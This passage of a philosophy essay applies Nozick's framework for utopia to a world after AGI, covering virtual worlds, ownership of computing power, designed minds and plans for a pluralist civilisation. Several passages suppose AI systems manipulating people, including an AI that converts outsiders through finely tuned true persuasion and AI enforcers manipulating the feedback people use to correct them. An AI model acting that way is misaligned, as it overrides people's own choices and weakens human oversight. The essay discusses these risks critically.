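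If moving were cheaper, fewer people would also stay in a community only because they can't afford to leave. But people who leave lose relationships too. A Hutterite who could reach another world in a second might still lose all his friends.

Singer's worry about egalitarian communities may weaken too. In the commune of ten, the high producers left because they could earn more outside. If machines did all the work, nobody's skills would earn more than anyone else's. Ten members who owned equal amounts of capital would have no financial reason to leave, even if they could leave freely.

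However, the same change removes a protection Nozick relied on, that other associations will bid for people who contribute. When labour is worth almost nothing, a community loses little income if a member leaves. People who own nothing would have only their company to offer, and they might be competing with artificial companions designed to be delightful.

### Who owns the machines?

The philosopher David Chalmers expects abundance in virtual worlds to remove a great deal of distributive injustice, because anyone can have a copy of a virtual house or island. Sand (2024), in *Technological Utopianism and the Idea of Justice*, quotes him and thinks the idea is valuable even if it is infeasible, because it makes us question whether scarcity is permanent. But the computers that run virtual worlds need chips, energy and space, and somebody owns these. Yampolskiy acknowledges that a superintelligent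 AI would have to allocate resources among the virtual universes and leaves this as an area of concern.

The importance of ownership depends on how much computing power each world takes. Suppose the northerners own 90 units of computing power and the southerners own 10, and each group still has fifty people. If a person's world takes one unit, the southerners can house only ten of their members, as on the island. If it takes a tenth of a unit, they can house all fifty with five units and have five left. Technology has solved the southerners' problem without redistribution. If they had started with no units, it would not have helped, because they would still need an owner's permission to exist anywhere.

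The surplus may not last either. Yampolskiy suggests that people might become software, which is easy to copy, and that several versions of one person could live in separate simulations. If each of the fifty southerners made one copy, they would fill all ten units. Another round of copying would leave half of them without a home. Computing power could therefore become scarce in an afternoon, much faster than land did as families had children over generations.

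Wealth could also become more unequal. In a 2025 essay, *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that once machines can fully replace workers, inequality will keep growing unless governments tax capital heavily. For example, two communities might each own 100 and earn 10 per cent a year. If one spends everything it earns and the other reinvests half, after fifty years the first will still own 100 and the second will own about 1,150. Nozick would see no injustice in this, and the first community may be comfortable, but the second can outbid it for anything whose supply is fixed.

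The largest resources left to claim are energy and matter in space. Yampolskiy cites an estimate by Bostrom that our supercluster of galaxies has enough energy for trillions of simulated universes, but the first company able to send out machines might claim much of it before anyone else could compete. On Nozick's version of the Lockean proviso, latecomers would have a complaint only if this left them worse off than a low baseline. If AGI had made them richer than anyone in history, they might have none. The dispute over rival rules for starting shares would then extend from land to resources in space.

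Owners of computers would also have powers that landlords lack. If you lived as software, they could pause you, copy you or alter your memory. You could leave only if someone sent you to another machine, so your right to leave would depend on whoever controlled the hardware.

Yampolskiy quotes the writer Daniel Faggella, who imagines a single power ruling the physical world and keeping everyone's computers safe, while people enjoy unlimited freedom inside them. This power's job resembles that of a minimal state. But unlike a minimal state's citizens, people living inside their protector's machines could not hide from it or take up arms against it.

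### What nobody can copy

A computer could give the herders an exact virtual copy of their valley, with no outsiders and no road. Herders who mainly want to migrate undisturbed might accept. But others believe that their ancestors entrusted this particular valley to them. Similarly, a widow may know that a copy of her wedding ring is exact and still want the one her husband gave her.

They might benefit if everyone else moved into virtual worlds, because the road builders could lose interest in the strip. But the computers running those worlds might need the river for power or cooling. Cea and colleagues object to Danaher's utopia partly because it would add to the environmental damage of automation. They draw on *buen vivir* ("good living"), a philosophy rooted in Latin American indigenous cultures that treats people, their communities and nature as interdependent. They also think virtual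 life would make relationships depend on technology and cut people off from nature. People who reject those values could still live virtually, but the objection about environmental damage is harder to avoid, because all the virtual worlds would run on computers on the same planet.

Rank is scarce however rich people are. If a hundred people all want to be among the top ten, ninety will be disappointed. According to The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work, what’s left*, the economist Fred Hirsch argued in the 1970s that as people grow wealthier, more of what they want is goods, like rank, whose value depends on what others have. Sand gives the example of houses, which people judge by the size of the houses nearby.

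Bostrom hopes people could agree to stop some of these contests, but he thinks others, such as sport, are worth keeping. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of *Deep Utopia* doubts that sport would survive as we know it. If people had artificial bodies, the richest competitor could buy the best one. Unequal ownership would then decide who wins, even if nobody lacked anything else.

Yampolskiy can offer everyone first place in a private universe, but the rivals there wouldn't be real people. This might satisfy someone who wants to feel admired. It wouldn't satisfy someone who wants the respect of her actual colleagues, or who wants to speak French with people who grew up speaking it. They need company that no computer can supply on demand, and private universes could make it harder to find because they free people from the compromises of village life. If most villagers prefer private universes,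 those who wanted a village are left without one, even though nobody has broken a rule or taken their land.

### Cruelty in other people's worlds

Separate worlds would protect people from their neighbours' noise, but they would not help people who object to what their neighbours do. Abolitionists would object to slavery even if it took place on a computer in another galaxy. Sand thinks it "highly unrealistic" to expect both complete freedom of movement and complete indifference between communities.

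Yampolskiy answers that the other inhabitants of a private universe could be characters without any inner life. A man who plays at owning slaves would then hurt nobody. But someone has to establish that the slaves feel nothing, which will be harder the more convincing they are. An authority would need access to everyone's private life to check every world for suffering. Without that access, it would have to take the slave owner's word.

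Yampolskiy claims that his scheme is better for everyone except people who value making other people's universes suit their occupants less well. This exception is meant for saboteurs, but it also covers the abolitionists, who want the slave owner to have less of what he wants. Like Bader's distinction between self-regarding and other-regarding preferences, the exception doesn't separate malice from conscience.

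The dispute about animals would change more. Cheap artificial meat could remove the main reason for slaughter, but some people would still want to keep wild nature, including predators. Bayesian Investor's *Deep Utopia* (2024) quotes a footnote in which Bostrom ridicules this wish. He imagines advanced visitors who insist on preserving Earth's ecosystem in its natural splendour, including its human predators, such as psychopaths. If he is right to ridicule it, people who oppose cruelty could demand more under abundance, because no one could still object that ending cruelty is too expensive.

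### The experience machine

Nozick himself gave a reason to distrust simulated lives. In Part I of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, he imagines a machine that could give you any experience you like. You would think you were writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. He asks whether you should plug in for life, and expects most readers to refuse. The Rotman Institute of Philosophy mentions two of his reasons: we want to do things, not just experience doing them, and the machine would confine us to a human-made reality. *Two Metaverse Dystopias* reports that Nozick later thought virtual reality seemed to have caught up with his example.

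Nozick's first reason counts heavily against a private universe, where you may believe you have made a friend although nobody is there. It counts much less against a virtual world that real people share. If you beat a real opponent at chess on a screen, you have really won. Danaher's *Virtual Reality and the Meaning of Life* argues that life in virtual worlds can be meaningful, and his case is strongest for shared ones. But Nozick's second reason applies to both kinds of world, because people made both.

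Yampolskiy suggests that users should probably "forget" that they are in a simulation, so that they don't come to feel that nothing outside their own minds is real. This makes the simulation more like Nozick's experience machine. Forgetting might make users happier, but it would also undermine their right to leave, because they can't decide to leave if they don't know there is an outside. Nozick worried about communities that keep their members ignorant of the alternatives, and these users would be similarly ignorant, though at their own earlier request.

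The framework doesn't require anyone to live in a virtual world. According to Astral Codex Ten's review, Bostrom briefly mentions zones without the technology of utopia, where people could climb a mountain and really die if they fell. The review raises the problem of a climber in a crevasse who changes her mind and begs for rescue. A policy of always rescuing climbers would remove the danger she wanted, while a policy of never rescuing them would let her die because of a choice she now regrets.

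The review also imagines future Amish who do heavy farm work knowing that they will go hungry if the corn fails. Today's Amish can value hard work partly because their families need the food. If their successors could end a famine by asking for help, they would be choosing to go hungry. Abundance would then have made the old way of life harder to live, even though everyone was free to imitate it.

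### Inhabitants made to order

Nozick foresaw another problem with worlds that people can create at will. You alone imagine your world and its inhabitants, so you could give them whatever wishes suited you. His model therefore excludes inhabitants who, by definition, most want to live in your world or to obey you.

He then notices that someone who understood conditioning could do through psychology what could not be done through logic, by imagining people with exactly the past experiences that would make them want to obey. So Nozick adds that a founder may not describe people in a way the founder knows will cause such wishes. He is willing to go on adding restrictions as people find new loopholes, provided the number of loopholes is finite. He wants these restrictions partly because his argument about bidding fails without them, since no rival world could attract people imagined in this way.

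In 1974, Nozick's rule against creating people designed to want to stay only fixed a problem in a thought experiment. But if computers can have minds with wishes of their own, a founder could fill a world with a thousand people who love his rule. Each would be free to leave at any moment, but none would want to. Their world would meet Nozick's definition of a stable association, so he had to rule it out separately.

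Bader suggests simplifying the model by generating its inhabitants at random, so that nobody can design them. This would work in the model, but a founder with a computer could still choose which minds to keep. If one random mind in 10,000 would love to obey him, he could generate ten million, keep the thousand who do and switch off the rest. In Nozick's model, the minds he rejected would move to worlds they had imagined for themselves. On a real computer, they would need someone to give them a place to live, and the restriction on founders does not cover what he owes them.

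A real framework could adopt Nozick's restriction as a law, but the law might forbid too much. It might forbid Amish parents to raise their children as they do, since they know that this upbringing makes most of the children want to stay. It might even forbid people to build an AI that wants to serve humanity, if that AI has a mind. One could say that the Amish allow for doubt, since up to 15 per cent of their children leave, while the founder does not. Drawing the line there seems reasonable, but it requires a judgement about how much a community may shape its members, and a community that regards perfect loyalty as the highest virtue would reject that judgement.

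Manufacturing willing members would also undermine Nozick's filter, because a world of a billion contented people may show only that its founder had enough computing power to create them.

### Making people content

Founders could also change the people who already exist. Suppose fifty of a world's thousand residents are unhappy there. Its owner could build them another world at a cost of 1,000 each, or pay 10 each for an AI to change what they want. Either way, everyone would end up in the community they liked best. Bader's point about brainwashing implies that the utopian argument gives no reason to prefer building the new world. He grants that most people would probably rather live in a world without brainwashing, but this isn't a preference about which association to belong to, so the test doesn't count it.

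Nozick's theory of rights would forbid the owner to rewrite anyone's mind by force, but it restricts persuasion much less. An AI that knew you thoroughly could persuade you without force or fraud, by telling you only true things, carefully chosen and timed. Suppose one missionary world used such an AI to convert 2 per cent of the people still outside it each year, and its converts never left. After fifty years it would have 64 per cent of the people who had started outside it. Nozick welcomed missionaries into the framework because they use only persuasion, but persuasion this effective would give them most of what imperialists want.

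A natural response is to count only preferences that are authentically a person's own. Danaher considers this in *What is Utopia?* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2016), using the example of a woman who wants to be a dancer because her domineering mother spent years convincing her that she did. He points out that people disagree about what makes a preference authentic. If all our desires have causes outside us, there may be no sharp line between the mother's pressure and an ordinary upbringing. A framework that drew one anyway would favor one view of how people should form their values.

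The line is no easier to draw when people change themselves. The founders of the commune of ten wanted to bind themselves to stay. If they could alter their own desires, they could make sure they never wished to leave, and they would need no contract or enforcement. Both halves of Nozick's book would permit this. Some people would see it as a perfect vow, while others would say a vow means nothing if you have removed the part of yourself that might break it.

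The founders might then ask for the same change in their children. Nozick seems to forbid this when he says that there are some things no one may choose for another. But parents have always tried to raise children who will want to stay, and he doesn't say how successful they are allowed to be.

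## What should plans for a pluralist civilization after AGI specify?

Nozick never said how successful parents may be at raising children who want to stay in their community. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander proposed a limit in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (Slate Star Codex Abridged, 2014). In the society he imagines, parents may bring up their children in their own beliefs, but every child must also take a class about the other communities they could join, taught by an outsider.

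Several people planning for AGI want many ways of life to coexist, as Alexander does, though he wasn't planning for AGI. They face the same choices he did about children, land and force.

### New islands for anyone who asks

Alexander imagines that a wizard discovers an empty archipelago and offers a free ship to any group of like-minded people large enough to start a self-sustaining colony. Each colony writes a charter and admits only people who agree with it. One bans sexual deviance, another has no business regulations, and a third, for people trying to lose weight, forbids open boxes of doughnuts. A united government, UniGov, commands an army that all the colonies fund. UniGov stops colonies from invading or seriously polluting one another, and gives a free ticket to anyone who wants to leave.

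Alexander notes that Nozick had a similar idea. He thinks UniGov does very little apart from working with children and adjusting taxes, but these are two of the issues Nozick's critics raise most forcefully. On neutrality, he says rival groups can live in peace only under a principle that doesn't let one philosophy judge the rest. He thinks libertarians, conservatives and leftists could each see the archipelago as their own utopia.

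He doesn't consider it a practical plan, because we have no empty archipelago. He also points out that Americans can already move between fifty states, or try to move to Canada, but very few do so for political reasons.

### A thousand times as much to share

The engineer Eric Drexler relies on growth instead of new land. In his talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018), he argued that advanced AI could multiply the world's resources by a thousand, and that people who understood this in advance would have much less reason to fight.

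Suppose two countries each hold half of everything, and growth will raise the total by 50 per cent. If one country takes 90 per cent of the new total, it ends up with 2.7 times what it had, and the other ends up with 30 per cent of what it had. If the total grows a thousandfold, the same division still makes the other country 200 times richer. The first becomes 1,800 times richer, but an equal split would have made it 1,000 times richer.

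Drexler measures benefits by the logarithm of resources, so each tenfold increase counts the same. On that scale, an equal split of the thousandfold total is worth 3 to each country, and the grab is worth about 3.26 to the winner. Sharing is better for the country if the grab has more than an 8 per cent risk of starting a war that destroys all the gains. With growth of only 50 per cent, the grab would be worth trying unless the risk of such a war exceeded 59 per cent.

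Drexler calls futures that almost everyone would strongly prefer to the present "Paretotopian", after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. He is mainly concerned with groups that already exist, so he doesn't explain how new communities would form. He wants policies that the US military, the Chinese Communist Party, billionaires and the rural poor could all accept. He hopes that countries could build defences that are useless for attack, so that none need fear the others. He doesn't propose a world government.

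The objection to Nozick's starting shares also applies here, because Drexler measures everyone's gain from what they hold now. He suggests that growth could end poverty while preserving relative wealth, so that billionaires build starships and the poor have orbital spacecraft. In the valley, the owners of the river strip could give it back to the herders and still be far richer than today. Drexler's test permits this but doesn't require it, even if the owners' grandparents stole the land. In a 2024 article, also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, he concedes that growth does less to reconcile people who value power over others.

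Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, adds trade between people with different moral views. For example, people with ordinary moral views might take the Milky Way, while a minority who want to maximize total well-being take every other galaxy we can reach. Both groups would get nearly everything they wanted. But trade works best when people want different things. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect two people who worship different gods to gain less from trading with each other than either would from trading with an environmentalist. Extra galaxies won't settle a dispute between two religions that both want the same hill in Jerusalem.

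Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that the outcome of any bargain depends on how much power each side has and on what happens if they fail to agree. Another danger is that someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless people who do care hand over some of their resources. More encouragingly for small communities, Moorhouse and MacAskill recommend giving a small fraction of all resources to people whose ideals can be satisfied with little. The herders want only one valley, so they might get it, but because it is a small concession rather than because it was theirs.

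### Leaving the destination open

In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill proposes aiming for an intermediate state from which people could work out where to go next, rather than choosing a final form of society. He compares this to a teenager who gets a good education before knowing what to do with her life. Adapting Rawls's idea of primary goods, he lists things that would help a society whatever its members' goals, such as material abundance, scientific knowledge, advanced technology and the ability to avoid war.

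Nagel's complaint against Rawls applies to this list too. Advanced technology is useful for most purposes, but less useful to people who want neighbours who also live without it. MacAskill also wants to encourage people to reflect on their values, which suits a university town better than it suits the herders, who don't regard their duty to the valley as something to reconsider. He calls the list provisional, and the essay leaves open how communities would form and who would enforce the rules.

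Joel Leibo, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and his co-authors doubt that reflection would lead people to agree. Their paper, *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (Leibo, Vezhnevets et al., 2025), compares society to a patchwork held together by laws, customs and negotiation. They start from existing communities and would let each one shape the behaviour of the AI systems it uses. Users, software developers, online platforms and regulators would share the work of setting and enforcing rules, with no single authority over them all.

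Leibo and colleagues also reject the other plans' explicit or implied claims to neutrality. They argue that even minimal moral principles carry the assumptions of a particular tradition, and they accept that communities may legitimately make demands on outsiders. One of their examples is indigenous communities that try to make developers negotiate under traditional rules of land tenure. The herders want something similar, which Nozick would deny them.

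But Leibo and colleagues don't say who should win if the developers refuse. They judge institutions largely by whether they keep the peace, and admit that people may go along with a rule because of coercion or habit. If the herders are few and unarmed, it might be easier to keep the peace by letting the road through than by stopping it.

### Six choices

A working plan would need to make at least six choices, and none of these writers makes all of them. If a plan leaves one out, whoever already holds the land, raises the children or commands the army will make that choice.

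| Choice | One option | Whom it burdens | Another option | Whom it burdens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting shares | Existing titles stand | Latecomers and peoples who lost their land | Everyone gets an equal share | Herders and others who need a lot of land |
| Exit terms | People leave freely with a share of common property | Communes and groups built on lasting promises | People leave with nothing and may owe a fee | Members who lose their faith, and the communities they would have joined |
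| Children and new minds | A central authority teaches them about other communities | Amish, Hutterites and other insular groups | Parents and makers decide what they learn | Groups like the Shakers, who must attract people raised elsewhere |
| Boundaries | Communities control only what they own | Herders, and towns that want a quiet holy day | Communities control a whole territory and what enters it | Missionaries, and minorities inside the territory |
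| Enforcement | One authority has the last word | Anarchists, and pacifists who must help to pay for it | Many authorities overlap | Small communities without strong allies |
| Shared goods | Only volunteers pay | Speakers of small languages, and people who want a whole country to show solidarity | Everyone must pay | Self-sufficient farmers, and people who object to what the money buys |

Planners can mix these options, for example by letting people leave with a small payment instead of a full share. Mixing them usually divides the burden between groups without removing it. The choices also affect one another. If every new mind gets an equal share of resources, communities that can copy their members will gain at the expense of communities that raise children.

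### Alexander's islands in detail

Alexander's plan is the best one to test against the table because he answers most of the questions. A free ship and empty land don't give every group an equal start. A group must be large enough to sustain a colony, so the twenty monks would have to join somebody else's. The herders have no use for a ship because they want a valley where other people already own land. In a passage about racial segregation, Alexander adds that richer communities should pay taxes to support poorer ones, and that reparations could help a community that starts with less. This would help the southerners on their crowded island, but a colony of strict libertarians would have to pay taxes it considers theft.

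Alexander's exit terms are generous to the person leaving, with one exception. Some parents might move to a colony with high taxes and excellent schools, then leave when their children have grown up. He would make them pay extra tax in their new home. He first considers sending the money to the old colony, but a lesbian who had fled a conservative Christian colony might then have to subsidise the people who oppressed her, so he suggests that UniGov could keep it.

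Suppose the colony spent 100,000 educating a child, and UniGov later collects 100,000 from the parents. The tax discourages other families from doing the same, but the colony is still 100,000 short. UniGov also has to distinguish families who took advantage of a colony from families who were escaping it, and some will have done both.

The compulsory class would be hard on the Amish and the Hutterites. It teaches what Alexander calls a "basic non-brainwashed view of the world", and somebody at UniGov must decide what that includes. The list of places to go always begins with the capital, which UniGov runs and which accepts everybody. Living in a big, open city is also a way of life, although Alexander describes the capital as a neutral option.

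Suppose that 10 per cent of the colonies' children leave home in each generation, that half of those go to the capital because they have nowhere else in mind, and that nobody ever leaves it. If births otherwise keep the population constant, the colonies would lose 23 per cent of their people to the capital over five generations. The class would also do little for an artificial mind designed by its maker to be loyal, because it could learn about every other colony and still never ask for a ticket.

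Alexander gives insular communities more control over their boundaries than Nozick does. Each colony decides how much information it receives from outside, and a colony that rejects modern technology can keep out televisions. This rule disadvantages missionaries, who can't convert people in colonies that block their message.

UniGov must also decide which harms between colonies to stop. Carbon emissions are an easy case, but Alexander himself warns that arguments about indirect harm never end, because every group can claim that whatever it dislikes damages society. A colony might likewise claim that its neighbour's casino harms it by luring its young people away, and UniGov would have to rule on the claim.

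In Alexander's account, if a colony uses any coercion to stop someone from leaving, UniGov burns its city and salts its fields. He is presumably exaggerating, but punishing a whole colony would also hurt the children the punishment was meant to protect.

Alexander expects most people to pay UniGov's taxes gladly because they are proud to belong to the archipelago. His Christians and atheists see each other as members of the same civilisation, like rival parties in one country. He thinks they would feel this way because UniGov protects each colony's way of life from pressure to conform. His plan depends on this loyalty, because without it any ruling about casinos or classes could start a rebellion. But a colony that kept losing its children to the capital might not feel protected, and a sect that believes it owes loyalty only to God would find it hard to share that pride.

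### Three ways to respond

If every option burdens somebody, a plan's designers could stop claiming neutrality and defend their values openly. They could say that the plan exists to let individuals choose how to live, and that this freedom matters more than duties people are born with. The herders would then at least know why they had lost, and could dispute the reason without having to uncover it first.

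But people who reject a plan for the whole of civilisation can't escape it by moving, as someone who dislikes Denmark's values can by going to another country. If someone who rejects the framework's values asks why she should obey it, its defenders can only repeat an argument she has already rejected, and then force her to comply. They could fairly reply that any other arrangement would also be forced on somebody who rejects it, but that doesn't give her a reason to accept theirs.

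Alternatively, a plan could include several kinds of jurisdiction. In open districts, people could sell their land and leave with a share of common property. In covenant districts, adults could bind themselves to a community for ten years. In trust districts, nobody could sell the land, and one body would govern the whole territory. The founders of the commune of ten could then make binding promises, and the herders could live under rules that treat the valley as indivisible. This is close to what Drexler meant by "many different policies that are compatible".

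Somebody still has to divide the land between the districts. Suppose 900 people choose open districts and 100 choose trust districts. If each kind of district gets half the land, people in the trust districts have nine times as much each. If everyone gets the same amount, the herders may not have enough. Exit rules also need someone to settle them. If a woman runs away from a covenant district after four years, the open district next door must either shelter her or send her back. The rule at that border determines how binding her promise was, so the districts can't really have separate exit rules unless a higher authority chooses which one applies there.

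A third approach is to let people revise the framework. In a comment on MacAskill's proposal, Charbel Raphael recommends trying out positive visions in small "mini-topias" while organisations that build superintelligence commit to keeping power distributed and avoiding irreversible decisions. Forethought's essay series *Better Futures*, which includes *Convergence and Compromise*, lists explicitly temporary commitments as one way to keep options open. This approach applies Nozick's reasoning about filters to the framework itself as well as to communities.

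Revision also harms people whose ways of life need guarantees that outlast those who made them. Suppose voters review the framework every twenty years, and each review has a 90 per cent chance of renewing the herders' protection. The protection then has only about a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten reviews. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that a majority could ban things that a minority values highly. Requiring a three-quarters majority for any change would make the herders safer, but it would also let just over a quarter of voters keep unfair starting shares that benefit them.

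MacAskill's essay contains the same tension. He wants viatopia to keep many futures possible, but also to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn its structures. The most promising compromise is to fix a few rules, such as the ban on conquest and the right to leave, and let people revise the others. The designers would then have to defend the fixed rules openly, because people who rejected those rules would have no later chance to change them.

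### When an AI enforces the rules

All this becomes more pressing if AI systems do the enforcing. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill described people handing more and more of society to AI decision makers with wide discretion. He said a handful of companies currently decide how these systems will use that discretion. In a framework for many communities, it would cover questions such as whether a fifteen-year-old runaway is old enough to choose her own home.

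Small communities could gain a lot from an AI that did this work well. Nobody could bribe or frighten it, and it could protect a pacifist village as reliably as a rich city. Moorhouse and MacAskill also expect that superintelligence could make contracts unbreakable, so groups that don't trust one another could still make deals.

But people sometimes have good reasons to stop enforcing a contract. The owners on Labadie Avenue signed their racial covenant in 1911 for fifty years, and the Supreme Court ended its enforcement in 1948. An AI that had to enforce whatever people signed would have kept Black families out until 1961, or for as long as the AI ran if the covenant had been perpetual.

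Perfect enforcement would also make it harder to change a law by disobeying it. The fathers in *Yoder* broke Wisconsin's school law before the courts decided it shouldn't apply to them. If an AI had made disobedience impossible, they could still have sued, but their children would have been in high school while they waited.

Disagreement among human judges can be useful because it helps people notice that a rule is doubtful. If a hundred judges heard cases like the runaway's, some would send the child home and others wouldn't. A hundred copies of one AI would probably all decide the same way, which would treat every community alike but also repeat any mistake in every case.

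Leibo and colleagues would try to prevent this by dividing authority, since they think the main danger is one group, human or artificial, gaining overwhelming power. But they also suggest that many specialised AI systems could branch off from one general model, whose provider would maintain the basic safety rules. If a hundred communities used versions of the same model, its provider would come close to being a central authority for all of them. Dividing power would therefore require several independent providers.

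Mistakes matter more if nobody can correct them. If the designers have an independent 80 per cent chance of getting each of the six choices roughly right, they have only a 26 per cent chance of getting all six roughly right. Under human officials, even a constitution that forbids amendment tends to change, because officials die and their successors read it differently. Nozick wanted the framework to stay voluntary forever, but in 1974 nobody could have built an enforcer that would hold people to that requirement for centuries.

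Voting on the rules may not be enough either, because an AI that enforces them could also influence the voters. Leibo and colleagues recognise that powerful AI systems might manipulate the feedback people use to correct them. They call for decentralised ways of giving feedback that grow stronger when someone tries to manipulate them, but this is more a goal than a method.

A plan should therefore specify who can change the rules, how large a majority they need, and what the AI must do while people disagree. The AI's authority could expire every twenty years unless people vote to renew it, so that a deadlock would end its power instead of making it permanent. But small communities would then lose the AI's protection, and a strong community that wanted its neighbours' land would have a reason to block the vote.
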